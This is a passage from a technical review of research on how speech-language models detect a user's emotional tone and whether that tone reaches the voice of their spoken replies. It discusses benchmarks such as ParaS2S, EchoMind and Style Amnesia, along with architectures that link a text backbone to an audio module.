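Qwen2.5-Omni recovered 36% of the gap for questions and statements. For emotion, it recovered 48% on one dataset and 24% on another. In seven of the 11 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a fair test, the late hidden states distinguished the categories well, but the answers reflected only part of that information. Exceptions included Audio Flamingo 3, which recovered 92% on one set of acted emotions.

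Peng and Nuchged then changed the hidden state that the model answers from. Adding the average difference between two categories' hidden states shifted the answer in the expected direction in all 18 tests. Copying in a state from a recording of the opposite category also shifted it that way. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a strong enough push made the model label all the angry recordings as angry, up from 37%, though the strongest pushes weren't selective.

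These edits show that the late state can control the answer, but this is partly expected. Peng and Nuchged chose the layer where the model's output vocabulary best separated the categories, at the position where the model was about to name one. Pushing the state towards "angry" there is close to pushing the model to say the word.

Neither study scored the voice of a reply, so neither shows whether its findings carry over to generated speech. They might not in Qwen2.5-Omni, because its Talker receives the Thinker's hidden states, and a mood that the Thinker represents but leaves out of its text could still affect the voice. Conversely, a model that correctly writes "the speaker sounds sad" may say so in a cheerful voice.

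### Scoring the spoken reply

*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of neutral sentences, each spoken in two contrasting ways that call for different replies. For example, a user can sound surprised or sad about bumping into an ex. An automatic judge uses a transcript of the reply and a description of its tone to give a single score from 1 to 5 for content and style together. The baseline is a cascade that transcribes the user's speech, so its language model never receives the tone. In the topline cascade, the language model gets the correct label for the user's style.

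| System | Average over all tests | Emotion tests with synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade without the user's tone | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.35 | 2.67 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 3.03 | 3.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.37 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4o (audio preview) | 3.40 | 3.63 |
| Gemini | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| Cascade given the correct style | 4.73 | 4.69 |

A model that ignores the voice typically scores near 3. Yang and colleagues found that models often earned 5 for one version of a sentence and 1 for the other. They conclude that existing models do about as well as the cascade, which can't detect tone of voice. The results for sarcasm and age support this conclusion better than the results for emotion, where every integrated model in the table except Kimi-Audio beat the cascade. Ten listeners who rated a sample also scored Qwen2.5-Omni above the cascade for emotion, 3.95 to 3.04.

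That advantage may lie mostly in the words. The scoring guide allows 4 points for suitable words in a tone that adds nothing, although it also gives a flat reply to a sad user only 2. In a separate test, four synthesizers read the same suitable replies, and expert listeners gave them average scores from 3.97 to 4.47. The integrated models GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Omni and GLM-4-Voice, which chose their own words, scored only 2.7 to 2.9, so most of their shortfall probably comes from wording. The automatic judge's results also suggest that the scores depend mostly on words. Its scores had a correlation of 0.757 with those of human experts without a description of the reply's tone, and 0.776 with one.

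*EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) scored the words and voice of replies separately. Zhou and colleagues wrote 1,137 neutral scripts and produced them with 39 vocal or background cues, including sadness, coughing and rain. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 61% of multiple-choice questions about the cues correctly. Its replies scored 2.92 out of 5 for how well their words took the cue into account, and 3.24 for vocal empathy. GLM-4-Voice answered only 26% of the questions correctly, but its replies scored 2.93 and 2.95. Zhou and colleagues suspect that GLM-4-Voice struggles with the multiple-choice format, so its low accuracy may be a poor measure of how well it perceives the cues.

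The vocal empathy score measures whether the reply mirrors the user's vocal style and emotional state, but a user who is shouting may prefer a calm answer. The score also comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ratings didn't match those of human raters on a sample of replies. Gemini gave Step-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and GPT-4o almost equal scores, from 3.27 to 3.35, while the human raters gave them 4.15, 3.73 and 2.49 respectively.

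*RoleBreak* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) comes closest to comparing how the user's mood affects the words and the voice of the reply. The researchers had PersonaPlex, a dialogue model that can listen while it speaks, play characters in long conversations, and ran the same conversations with the user's lines in a neutral, angry, sad or happy voice. Across the four voices, 50.4% to 56.0% of replies met the criteria for staying in character, and 9.5% to 10.0% had a suitable vocal emotion.

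These results don't establish that the user's mood reached PersonaPlex's words but not its voice. The emotion score records only whether the voice matched an emotion that annotators had accepted for that turn. If the annotators accepted only sadness, and a happy user made the model sound surprised instead of neutral, the score wouldn't change. Wang, Liu and colleagues also don't report how much the scores vary between identical runs, so some of the difference in how well the model stayed in character could be chance.

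In their cascades, replacing a language model of 2 billion parameters with one of 27 billion while keeping the same synthesizer raised the score for staying in character from 58.6% to 80.3%. The score for vocal emotion rose only from 13.0% to 14.1%, so better wording evidently did little for the voice. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 14.0% on vocal emotion and Qwen3-Omni 13.8%, so neither gained a visible advantage from the extra information its Talker receives. However, such low scores make differences hard to detect, and the classifier may miss a mildly sympathetic tone.

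### What a hint reveals

The reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni seems to sometimes detect a user's mood but not act on it unless reminded to listen. *ParaBridge* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on requests that call for a different answer depending on who is speaking, how they sound or what is in the background, such as a child asking about a kitchen knife. A general reminder to listen raised the share of cases in which the model adjusted its answer from 14.6% to 29.0%. In the cases that depended on the user's emotion, the share rose from 0% to 29.4%.

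The model had therefore detected some cues that it didn't use by default. General caution doesn't seem to explain the gain, because the reminded model wrongly adjusted its answer in only 6% of matched cases with a harmless cue, such as an adult's voice. But the effect faded quickly, and when the cue had to carry over to the third turn of a conversation, the reminded model adjusted its answer in about 4% of the cases involving children.

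On EchoMind, the reminder raised the average of four scores for the reply's text from 3.27 to 4.31. The score that concerns the user's voice rose by 0.84 and the score for natural wording rose by 1.48, so the reminder also improved the replies in ways that had little to do with hearing the mood.

Wang, Ni and colleagues then trained the model to answer as if it had been given the reminder, which raised the 14.6% to 40.3%. The hidden states changed noticeably only in the last two of 48 layers, which suggests that training mainly altered how the model turns existing information into words. In Qwen3-Omni, such a late change would probably affect the voice only through those words, because the Talker doesn't receive the Thinker's hidden states for the text.

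Zhou and colleagues gave a stronger hint by naming the vocal cue in text alongside the audio, and they also scored the voice. Vocal empathy scores rose from 3.24 to 3.75 for Qwen2.5-Omni, from 3.20 to 4.04 for Step-Audio, and from 3.34 to 4.42 for GPT-4o. The audio modules were unchanged, so they could evidently produce more fitting speech than they normally did. However, the wording of the replies also changed, which could account for some of the gain. Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker also has access to the conversation history, so the hint may have reached it without going through the Thinker's planning.

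*Sympatheia* (2026) reports that other voice assistants often gave the same or nearly the same reply when only the emotion stated in the prompt changed. Because the prompt stated the emotion, the assistants didn't have to detect it from speech, so the failure came after perception.

### Models remember styles that they stop using

Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025), in *Style Amnesia*, studied a related failure in which the user does name the style. They told models at the start of a conversation to keep speaking in a certain way, such as sadly or slowly, and then talked with them for four turns on each of 100 topics. An emotion classifier checked whether each reply sounded sad. The table shows the average drop in success rate from the first turn to later turns. Lin and colleagues also repeated the test with the model restating the instruction before each later reply.

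| Model | Recalled the instruction in turn 4 | Drop in sad delivery (points) | Drop when the model restated the instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live | 97% | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 26.7 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 65.3 | 30.3 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 55% | 14.0 | 11.0 |

The three proprietary models could still retrieve the instruction when asked, so forgetting can't explain why they stopped sounding sad. But a model that can retrieve an instruction may not use it for every reply. Restating the instruction cut the drop by about half in GPT-4o mini, which shows that its audio stages could still produce a sad voice in later turns. Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in how the model uses the instruction or passes it on. Step-Audio 2 mini did forget some instructions, so it probably fails in more than one place.

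Lin and colleagues found that sadness and anger faded from the wording as well as the voice. Since an audio module doesn't choose the words, this also points to a stage before that module. But the two measures aren't fully independent, because less emotional words can lead to a less emotional delivery and can influence the classifier.

Lin and colleagues also measured attention in Step-Audio 2 mini, or how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. For speed instructions, the share of attention that went to the instruction fell from over 8% in the first turn to under 0.6% in the fourth. This fits the idea that the model stops using the instruction, but any fixed passage tends to get a smaller share as a conversation grows, and Lin and colleagues didn't test whether raising the attention would restore the style. Because the model interleaves text and speech in one transformer, the measurement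 also can't separate planning the reply from choosing its speech tokens.

### Where could the mood get lost?

When a model registers a mood but its voice doesn't adapt, the backbone may not use the mood, the hand-over may not transmit it, or the audio module may not act on it. If the voice can adapt only when every link works, the chance that it does is a product:

$$P(\text{adapts}) = P(\text{heard}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{heard}) \times P(\text{passed on} \mid \text{used}) \times P(\text{voiced} \mid \text{passed on})$$

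Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model has values of 0.85, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.90, and another has 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.25. Both adapt their voice 17% of the time, and both would show the same gap between a good encoder probe result and a flat reply, but the low value belongs to the backbone in the first model and the audio module in the second. The formula also leaves out paths that bypass the backbone. Qwen3-Omni's Talker receives features of the user's audio, so its voice could in principle adapt even if the Thinker doesn't use the mood when it writes the reply.

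Researchers could separate these explanations in Qwen2.5-Omni by recording "I took the dog in this morning" in a shaking voice and in a cheerful one, then forcing the model to answer both with the same bland words, such as "Thanks for letting me know". They would sample each spoken reply many times and measure whether the two sets sound different.

If the replies sound the same, the researchers would next run the model with a written note saying that the user is close to tears. They would copy the Thinker's hidden states for the reply from that run into the run without the note. They would leave the Talker's other inputs unchanged, so that the note couldn't affect it through the conversation history. They would also train probes to test whether the user's mood can be decoded from the Thinker's states for the user's speech and from the copied states.

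| Effect of the copied states on the voice | What the probes find | Likely weak link |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler | No mood in the states for the user's speech | Hearing |
| Gentler | Mood in the states for the user's speech | The backbone's use of what it heard |
| None | No mood in the copied states | The backbone's use of the note, or the hand-over |
| None | Mood in the copied states | The audio module |

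For the third row, the researchers would also need to probe the Thinker's other layers. If they find the user's mood there but not in the states passed to the Talker, the information is being lost in the hand-over.

In the last row, the Talker might be unable to speak gently, or it might be able to but not use the Thinker's hidden states. To find out which, researchers could start the reply with speech tokens from one of the Talker's own gentle readings and let the Talker continue. The tokens would have to come from the model's own output because, when Yang and colleagues wrote their paper, Alibaba hadn't released the tokenizer that converts recordings into Qwen2.5-Omni's speech tokens. If the Talker keeps speaking gently, it can produce the tone but doesn't take it from the Thinker.

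## What do changes to the link between the modules reveal?

Several research groups have rebuilt the link between a backbone and its audio module, retrained part of the model, and reported a more expressive voice. These systems show what information a backbone can supply and how an audio module can learn to use it. They are weaker evidence about what determines tone in the original models. In the study with the most complete comparisons, about 70% of the improvement over the original model appeared even when the speech-token generator received only the words of the reply from the backbone.

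### Why a better voice is ambiguous

Success with a frozen backbone, as in the retraining test described earlier, can show that the backbone's hidden states contain usable information about tone, but not that the original generator used that information. If researchers also train the backbone, the training may have added the information.

The new parts can also improve the voice independently of the link. A replacement generator has its own pretraining, and researchers usually train it on livelier recordings than the original developers used. A generator trained on actors' speech will probably sound more expressive even if it receives only text. The most useful comparison is therefore between two retrained models with the same generator and recordings, only one of which has the new link.

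### A narrow channel for intent

Wang, Wei and colleagues argue that hidden states trained to predict text are poorly suited to expressive speech. To fix this, they built SA-SLM (Self-Aware Speech Language Model). They kept the Thinker of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a smaller version of the model in the neuron experiments, and replaced its Talker with a generator initialized from CosyVoice2's weights.

SA-SLM is based on the premise that hidden states change quickly from token to token because they follow the words, while an emotional tone should change slowly over a sentence. It therefore compresses each hidden state into an "intent" vector. The generator still gets each word from its token embedding, but the intent vector rescales and shifts that embedding. The generator also receives tokens made from the user's audio, which bypass the Thinker.

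The training objective begins as a trade-off between two amounts of information:

$$\max \; I(F; Y \mid R) - \beta \, I(Z; E)$$

$E$ is the embeddings of the reply's words, $Z$ is the intent vectors, and $F$ is the embeddings after the intent vectors have adjusted them. $Y$ is the speech the model should produce, and $R$ is the user's audio. The first term rewards adjusted embeddings that help predict the speech better than the user's audio alone does. The second penalizes intent vectors that merely repeat the words, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

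The second term is too hard to compute, so Wang, Wei and colleagues use an upper bound instead. Because the model computes the intent vectors $Z$ only from the hidden states $H$, the data processing inequality guarantees that $I(Z; E) \le I(Z; H)$. Reducing the information that the intent vectors take from the hidden states therefore limits how much they can repeat the words. This penalizes information about emotion as much as information about words, so the first term has to preserve whatever helps predict the speech.

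In practice, the model minimizes this loss:

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, F, R) + \beta \sum_i D_i$$

The first sum is the usual penalty for giving the correct next speech token a low probability. Each $D_i$ is the price of the information in one intent vector. To produce that vector, a small network turns the hidden state into a bell curve for each entry $k$, with mean $\mu_{i,k}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{i,k}$, and draws a random value from it. The price depends on how far each curve is from a reference curve centred on 0.95 times the previous token's mean, with a standard deviation of 0.5:

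$$D_i = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k \left[ \log \frac{0.5^2}{\sigma_{i,k}^2} + \frac{\sigma_{i,k}^2 + (\mu_{i,k} - 0.95\,\mu_{i-1,k})^2}{0.5^2} - 1 \right]$$

The logarithm penalizes very narrow curves, so the vector can't encode fine detail without a large penalty. The $\sigma_{i,k}^2$ in the fraction penalizes very wide curves, and the squared difference penalizes sudden changes. If an entry has a mean of 1 at one token, keeping it at 1 for the next token adds 0.005 to the penalty, while flipping it to −1 adds about 7.6. The vector is therefore penalized much less for holding a steady sympathetic tone throughout "I'm sorry to hear that" than for changing with each word.

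A smooth vector doesn't have to represent emotion, though. It could encode that the whole sentence is an apology, which is a property of the words that also changes slowly. The objective doesn't distinguish this from a tone that can't be inferred from the words.

In the first of three training stages, Wang, Wei and colleagues trained only the generator and the part that applies the intent vectors, using about 2,000 hours of synthetic question-and-answer speech. In the second, they also trained the last layer of the Thinker's language model, using about 800 hours of expressive speech. They updated that layer using errors from both the text and the speech, so it could learn to supply information about delivery.

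The third stage was a form of self-reward. For each user recording, the model generated 32 spoken versions of its reply, along with criteria for judging their emotion, prosody and naturalness. It scored each version against those criteria. Any version with a word error rate above 20% scored zero. The model learned to prefer its best versions to a reading by a text-to-speech system that had no access to the conversation, and to prefer that reading to its worst versions.

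### How much did the intent path add?

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested several versions on EchoMind, the benchmark of vocal cues from the previous section. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how well the delivery suited the conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the overall scores after the second stage, before self-reward:

| What the generator gets besides the words | Without user audio | With user audio | Word error rate with user audio |
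|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the hidden states | 4.17 | 4.17 | 3.6% |
| Hidden states added to the embeddings | 4.19 | 4.20 | 8.3% |
| Hidden states that rescale the embeddings, uncompressed | 4.14 | 4.22 | 6.5% |
| Compressed intent vectors | 4.21 | 4.31 | 4.7% |

Removing the intent path lowers the score from 4.31 to 4.17, and removing the user's audio lowers it to 4.21. Adding only the intent path to the words-only version raises the score by 0.04, adding only the user's audio doesn't change it, and adding both raises it by 0.14. The two inputs therefore seem to work mainly in combination, with an interaction of 0.10, calculated as in the earlier worked example.

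This may be because the generator needs the Thinker's interpretation of the conversation to determine how to respond to the sound of the user's voice. But the differences are small on a five-point scale, and the scores come from a single AI judge, without margins of error. The weaker versions' scores also vary by several hundredths of a point with no clear pattern, so the interaction could be partly noise.

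Self-reward raised the overall score only from 4.31 to 4.33. When a larger model with 30 billion parameters did the scoring, the result was 4.38. Wang, Wei and colleagues don't report a version with the Thinker's last layer frozen, so the contribution of training that layer is unknown.

The largest gain came with the new generator, which scored 4.17 without receiving hidden states or the user's audio. The original Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 3.79, although its Talker receives hidden states from the Thinker. The difference accounts for 0.38 of the total improvement of 0.54. Better wording probably doesn't explain it, since the text of the finished model's replies scored 4.56 for how well it fitted the context, compared with 4.54 for the original. The most likely causes are CosyVoice2's pretraining and the expressive recordings.

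Pitch variation supports the same conclusion. A standard measure of it rose from 42.9 in the original model to 60.4 in the version with user audio but no hidden states. Adding the intent path lowered it slightly, to 58.4. So the new generator and its training made the voice livelier, and if the intent path helped, it did so by fitting that liveliness to the conversation.

The table also weakens the case against ordinary hidden states. Adding them directly to the embeddings more than doubled the word error rate and barely improved the delivery. Wang, Wei and colleagues use this version to represent how Qwen2.5-Omni connects its modules. But the original Qwen2.5-Omni, which has the same connection and much more training, had a word error rate of only 4.1%. A Talker can evidently learn to use ordinary hidden states without making many word errors, so the errors here may come from the new generator's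 shorter training.

Even a text-to-speech system can do well on this test if it is given the right emotion. CosyVoice2 scored 4.23 when Wang, Wei and colleagues gave it reference replies and the correct emotion labels, compared with 4.33 for the finished SA-SLM, 4.25 for Qwen3-Omni and 4.41 for GPT-4o. Three human listeners also preferred SA-SLM to Qwen3-Omni, by a net margin of 14 percentage points. The listeners didn't compare versions with and without the intent path, which would have been a better test of the link.

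### Was the emotion already in the hidden states?

Wang, Wei and colleagues trained linear probes to identify emotion at three points in SA-SLM. Accuracy was 18.1% for the token embeddings, 41.4% for the hidden states and 64.5% for the intent vectors. They interpret the low score for token embeddings as evidence that the words alone don't reveal the intended expression.

The increase from 41.4% to 64.5% must mean that the compression put emotion into a form that is easier to decode with a linear probe. By the data processing inequality, the intent vectors can't contain more information about emotion than the hidden states, because the model computes each vector from one hidden state plus random noise. The new form might also be easier for the generator to use, but the ratings improved only modestly, so the practical benefit was probably small.

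The comparison with token embeddings is harder to interpret. If the probe was given one token at a time, without the whole-sentence baseline recommended earlier, the emotion could still be just as predictable from all the reply's words together, despite the low score.

If the hidden states in this test came from the model with the trained last layer, some of the 41.4% may reflect what that layer learned from expressive speech. But the layer computes its output from the frozen layers below it, so any information about the conversation that reached the intent vectors must already have been present in those layers, perhaps in a form that the original Talker couldn't use.

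An anonymous project page describes a speech-token generator connected directly to those lower layers, reading layers 0 to 6 of a frozen Qwen2.5-Omni Thinker. It reports that probes for paralinguistic events performed best near layer 4, and that delivery was better when the generator read shallow layers instead of middle or deep ones. The page doesn't fully describe the experiments, so this is weak evidence. Its probes also fall below a random baseline in the late layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 74% accuracy for speaking style that Koduru and colleagues found in the last layer they tested.

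### Training the backbone to plan the emotion

SA-SLM's training doesn't specify what the intent vectors should contain. In *Empathy Omni*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a backbone to predict a specific emotional plan by outputting, with every text token, a vector of 768 numbers that describes how the voice should sound at that point. A reply can therefore start gently with "I'm sorry to hear that" and sound more encouraging a few words later.

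The targets came from an emotion encoder run on recordings of suitable replies. The encoder produces vectors at a steady rate, but words vary in length, so an alignment method matched each text token to a stretch of audio. Each token's target was the average of the vectors in its stretch. The backbone learned to predict these targets and the next word at the same time.

The speech-token generator receives the words, the backbone's hidden states and the predicted emotional plan. A learned gate mixes the words with the hidden states, and the plan then rescales and shifts the mixture. During training, the generator first received emotion vectors from the real target speech. The researchers then gradually mixed in the backbone's predictions so that the generator would learn to work with the imperfect plans it receives in use.

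They tested the model on 1,000 emotional queries, with and without the module that combines these inputs:

| Version | Emotion score from GPT-4o | Listener rating | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 3.97 | 4.23 | 5.61% |
| Without the combining module | 3.15 | 3.85 | 6.42% |

GPT-4o scored each reply from a transcript and an emotion label produced by a speech classifier, without the audio. The module comes after the backbone has chosen the words, so removing it should change the delivery but not the text. The lower score is therefore better evidence about delivery than a comparison with another company's model would be. The 25 listeners, who heard the audio, also rated the reduced version lower. Its word errors rose only slightly, which suggests that its speech was still mostly intelligible.

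But this ablation removes both the emotional plan and the way the generator combines words with hidden states. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report from informal listening that speech without the plan sounds flat, but they don't give separate scores. It is also unclear whether they retrained the generator without the module or removed the module without retraining. A generator trained with a plan may sound flat when the plan is removed, even if it could have learned to produce expressive speech without one.

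The backbone plans emotion here because the researchers fine-tuned it on dialogues that included 200,000 emotional examples, many of them synthetic speech with an assigned emotion. The model shows that a backbone can learn to plan emotion token by token, but not that Qwen2.5-Omni's Thinker does so without such training. It is also unclear how much the plan varies within a reply, because a synthetic reply with one emotion label might produce much the same vector for every word. To test this, the researchers could keep a reply's words and hidden states, insert the plan from another reply, and check whether the voice changes where the plan does.

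### What a frozen text model can support

In *FreezeEmpath*, Hong, Zhou and Feng (2026) kept the backbone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, frozen and trained everything around it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a text model that was never trained to listen or speak. If a new audio module learns to produce a suitable tone from the backbone's output, the backbone doesn't need to have learned anything about voices.

On the input side, a small network condenses the user's vocal emotion into one vector. The model places this vector between a few ordinary words in the backbone's input, much like a typed note about the user's tone. On the output side, a speech-token generator receives the reply's text tokens and the backbone's hidden states. The generator was initialized from a language model with half a billion parameters.

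Hong and colleagues trained this generator on synthetic speech. They sorted the backbone's text replies into categories such as excitement and comfort, and chose emotional recordings for each category. IndexTTS2 then produced speech tokens for each reply, using a recording from the matching category as its emotional reference. The generator learned to predict those tokens, so training required no real conversations between emotional speakers.

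The new model averaged 7.24 out of 10 for emotional fit and naturalness, against 5.91 for a cascade in which IndexTTS2 read the same kind of reply with a neutral emotional reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a voice 10 points if it both suited the user's emotion and sounded natural, 5 if it did only one of these, and 1 if it did neither. The cascade had a lower word error rate (3.39% against 5.13%).

The generator can therefore learn to turn a text model's output into emotional speech, but the experiment doesn't show that it needs the hidden states to do so. Hong and colleagues chose each training emotion to suit the text of the reply, so a generator that ignored the hidden states could still learn from the words that "I'm so sorry you're going through this" belongs to the comforting category and should sound gentle. They don't report a version that receives only the words.

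The cascade was also instructed to sound neutral, which handicapped it unnecessarily. A fairer cascade would sort each reply into a category and give IndexTTS2 the matching emotional recording. The researchers made the training speech this way, so such a cascade might do as well as the model trained on it.

Other tests show that the user's mood affected the backbone's choice of words. GPT-4o rated the empathy of the text replies at 7.63 out of 10 with the emotion vector. When the researchers used a written transcript and emotion label instead, the score was 8.21 with the correct label and 6.03 with a random one. The mood could therefore affect the voice through the wording alone, with the frozen backbone writing a sympathetic sentence and the generator reading it gently.

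### Instructions that people can read

Hidden states and intent vectors are hard for people to interpret, so some designers have the backbone describe the delivery in words instead. *JoyAI-Talker* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese retailer JD.com whose Thinker can write a speaking instruction before the text of its reply. For a user whose dog has died, the instruction might specify a soft, slow voice. The Thinker can also insert any of ten vocal events, including a sigh and a laugh, at a particular point in the sentence.

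The Talker receives the instruction, the text and a fixed speaker identity, but no hidden states from the Thinker. A person monitoring the system can therefore read everything the Thinker passes to the Talker about how to speak, including any instruction to sneer. They could also delete or replace the instruction without finding the relevant neurons.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a written instruction can't carry the user's exact pitch movements and small hesitations. It also leaves most details of the delivery open. "Soft and slow" fits many readings of the same sentence, so the Talker still determines where the pauses fall and which word is stressed.

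The instruction is optional. When the Thinker doesn't write one, the Talker infers a style from the text, as the synthesizer does in a cascade. The component that sets the overall tone can therefore change from one reply to the next. A log of the instructions would show when the Thinker set it, but Bai and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

They also don't compare the same reply with and without its instruction, so they don't measure how well the Talker follows it. Their empathy tests rate the text and not the voice. They trained the Talker on expressive speech from films and television, converted to the assistant's voice, so it may sound expressive even without an instruction.

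The Thinker's written reasoning records the user's apparent emotion before it replies, which makes this earlier step easier to check. The Thinker identified the emotion correctly 79.6% of the time when asked directly, but 72.8% of the time in the reasoning it wrote while preparing a reply. If the voice is wrong, a developer can check whether the Thinker misidentified the emotion, identified it but gave an unsuitable instruction, or gave a good instruction that the Talker didn't follow.

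### Writing the melody as tokens

*PROSODYLM* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having the language model specify the prosody of every word. The model writes a sentence as text, then goes through it again and gives each word five values: average sound length, pitch range, typical pitch, pitch slope and loudness. It also specifies the pause before each word. Each value is one of 512 levels, so people can read whether "sorry" is long, quiet or falling in pitch.

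A modified text-to-speech decoder expands these values into finer variations in the voice. In this design, the language model selects the broad melody and timing, because it outputs them as tokens. The decoder still controls how the pitch moves within a word. It also has more control over voice quality, because the tokens don't describe it. For example, the language model can specify that "sorry" should be low and slow, but not that it should be breathy.

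This work is also the best test of whether expressive training data is enough to produce expressive speech. Qian and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 29,900 hours of audiobooks. They then repeated the training with the same data and settings but replaced the prosody tokens with Mimi codes or GLM-4-Voice's tokens. If the audiobooks alone were responsible for the expressive speech, all three versions should have learned to vary their prosody.

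In one test, the models read a quotation followed by "he said in a high voice" or "he said in a low voice". In another, the text only implied the voice by describing the character, for example as an excited little fox. In a third, two characters had spoken with contrasting voices, and the models had to preserve the contrast when they spoke again. The table shows the average differences between the paired readings, where larger positive numbers are better. Pitch is presumably in hertz.

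| Test | Prosody tokens | Mimi codes | GLM-4-Voice tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch, voice stated | 18.5 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Pitch, voice implied | 21.9 | 5.8 | −3.4 |
| Pitch, contrast between characters | 47.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Loudness, voice implied | 0.061 | 0.104 | 0.081 |

The form of the tokens made a large difference to pitch, even though the training data was the same. The model with prosody tokens also learned to stress a corrected word. For example, after someone mishears "pushed" as "dragged", it raises the pitch on "pushed" and lowers it on the words that follow. Most of the comparison models didn't do this. The advantage didn't extend to loudness.

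Moshi's own backbone may still be able to control pitch despite these results. Moshi learned from 7 million hours of audio, over 200 times as much, and a language model may need more examples to learn to interpret Mimi codes. Data and tuning matter too, since GPT-4o changed its pitch by 115 in the first test, six times as much as the model with prosody tokens. Qian and colleagues tested storytelling, not conversation, so a model that follows "in a high voice" might still fail to detect that a user needs comfort.

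### Separating the link from the training data

SA-SLM's comparisons suggest that a new generator and expressive recordings can account for most of an improvement. The prosody-token experiment shows that the same recordings can produce very different results depending on what the language model has to predict. Neither finding shows how much a dialogue model's audio module relies on hidden states for tone, because that also depends on whether using them helps the module fit its training data.

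If every sympathetic reply in the training data has sympathetic words, a generator can predict the gentle voice from the text, and the hidden states add little. The FreezeEmpath data is close to this case. Removing the link from a model trained on such data might barely affect the voice, even if the hidden states contain detailed information about the user's mood.

Researchers could instead build a training set in which the same bland reply follows different conversations. "Thanks for letting me know" would sound gentle after news of a death, cheerful after news of a promotion and brisk after a change of meeting time. In the two-Talker test proposed earlier for the Qwen models, the Talker that doesn't receive the Thinker's hidden states would then have only the text of the reply, which doesn't indicate the tone. The test would work only if neither Talker received the user's audio or the earlier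 conversation by another route.

If the other Talker chose correctly in new conversations, the frozen backbone must supply usable information about tone beyond the words. To find out whether the original model uses that information, researchers would still have to swap its hidden states between conversations, with its own Talker and no retraining.
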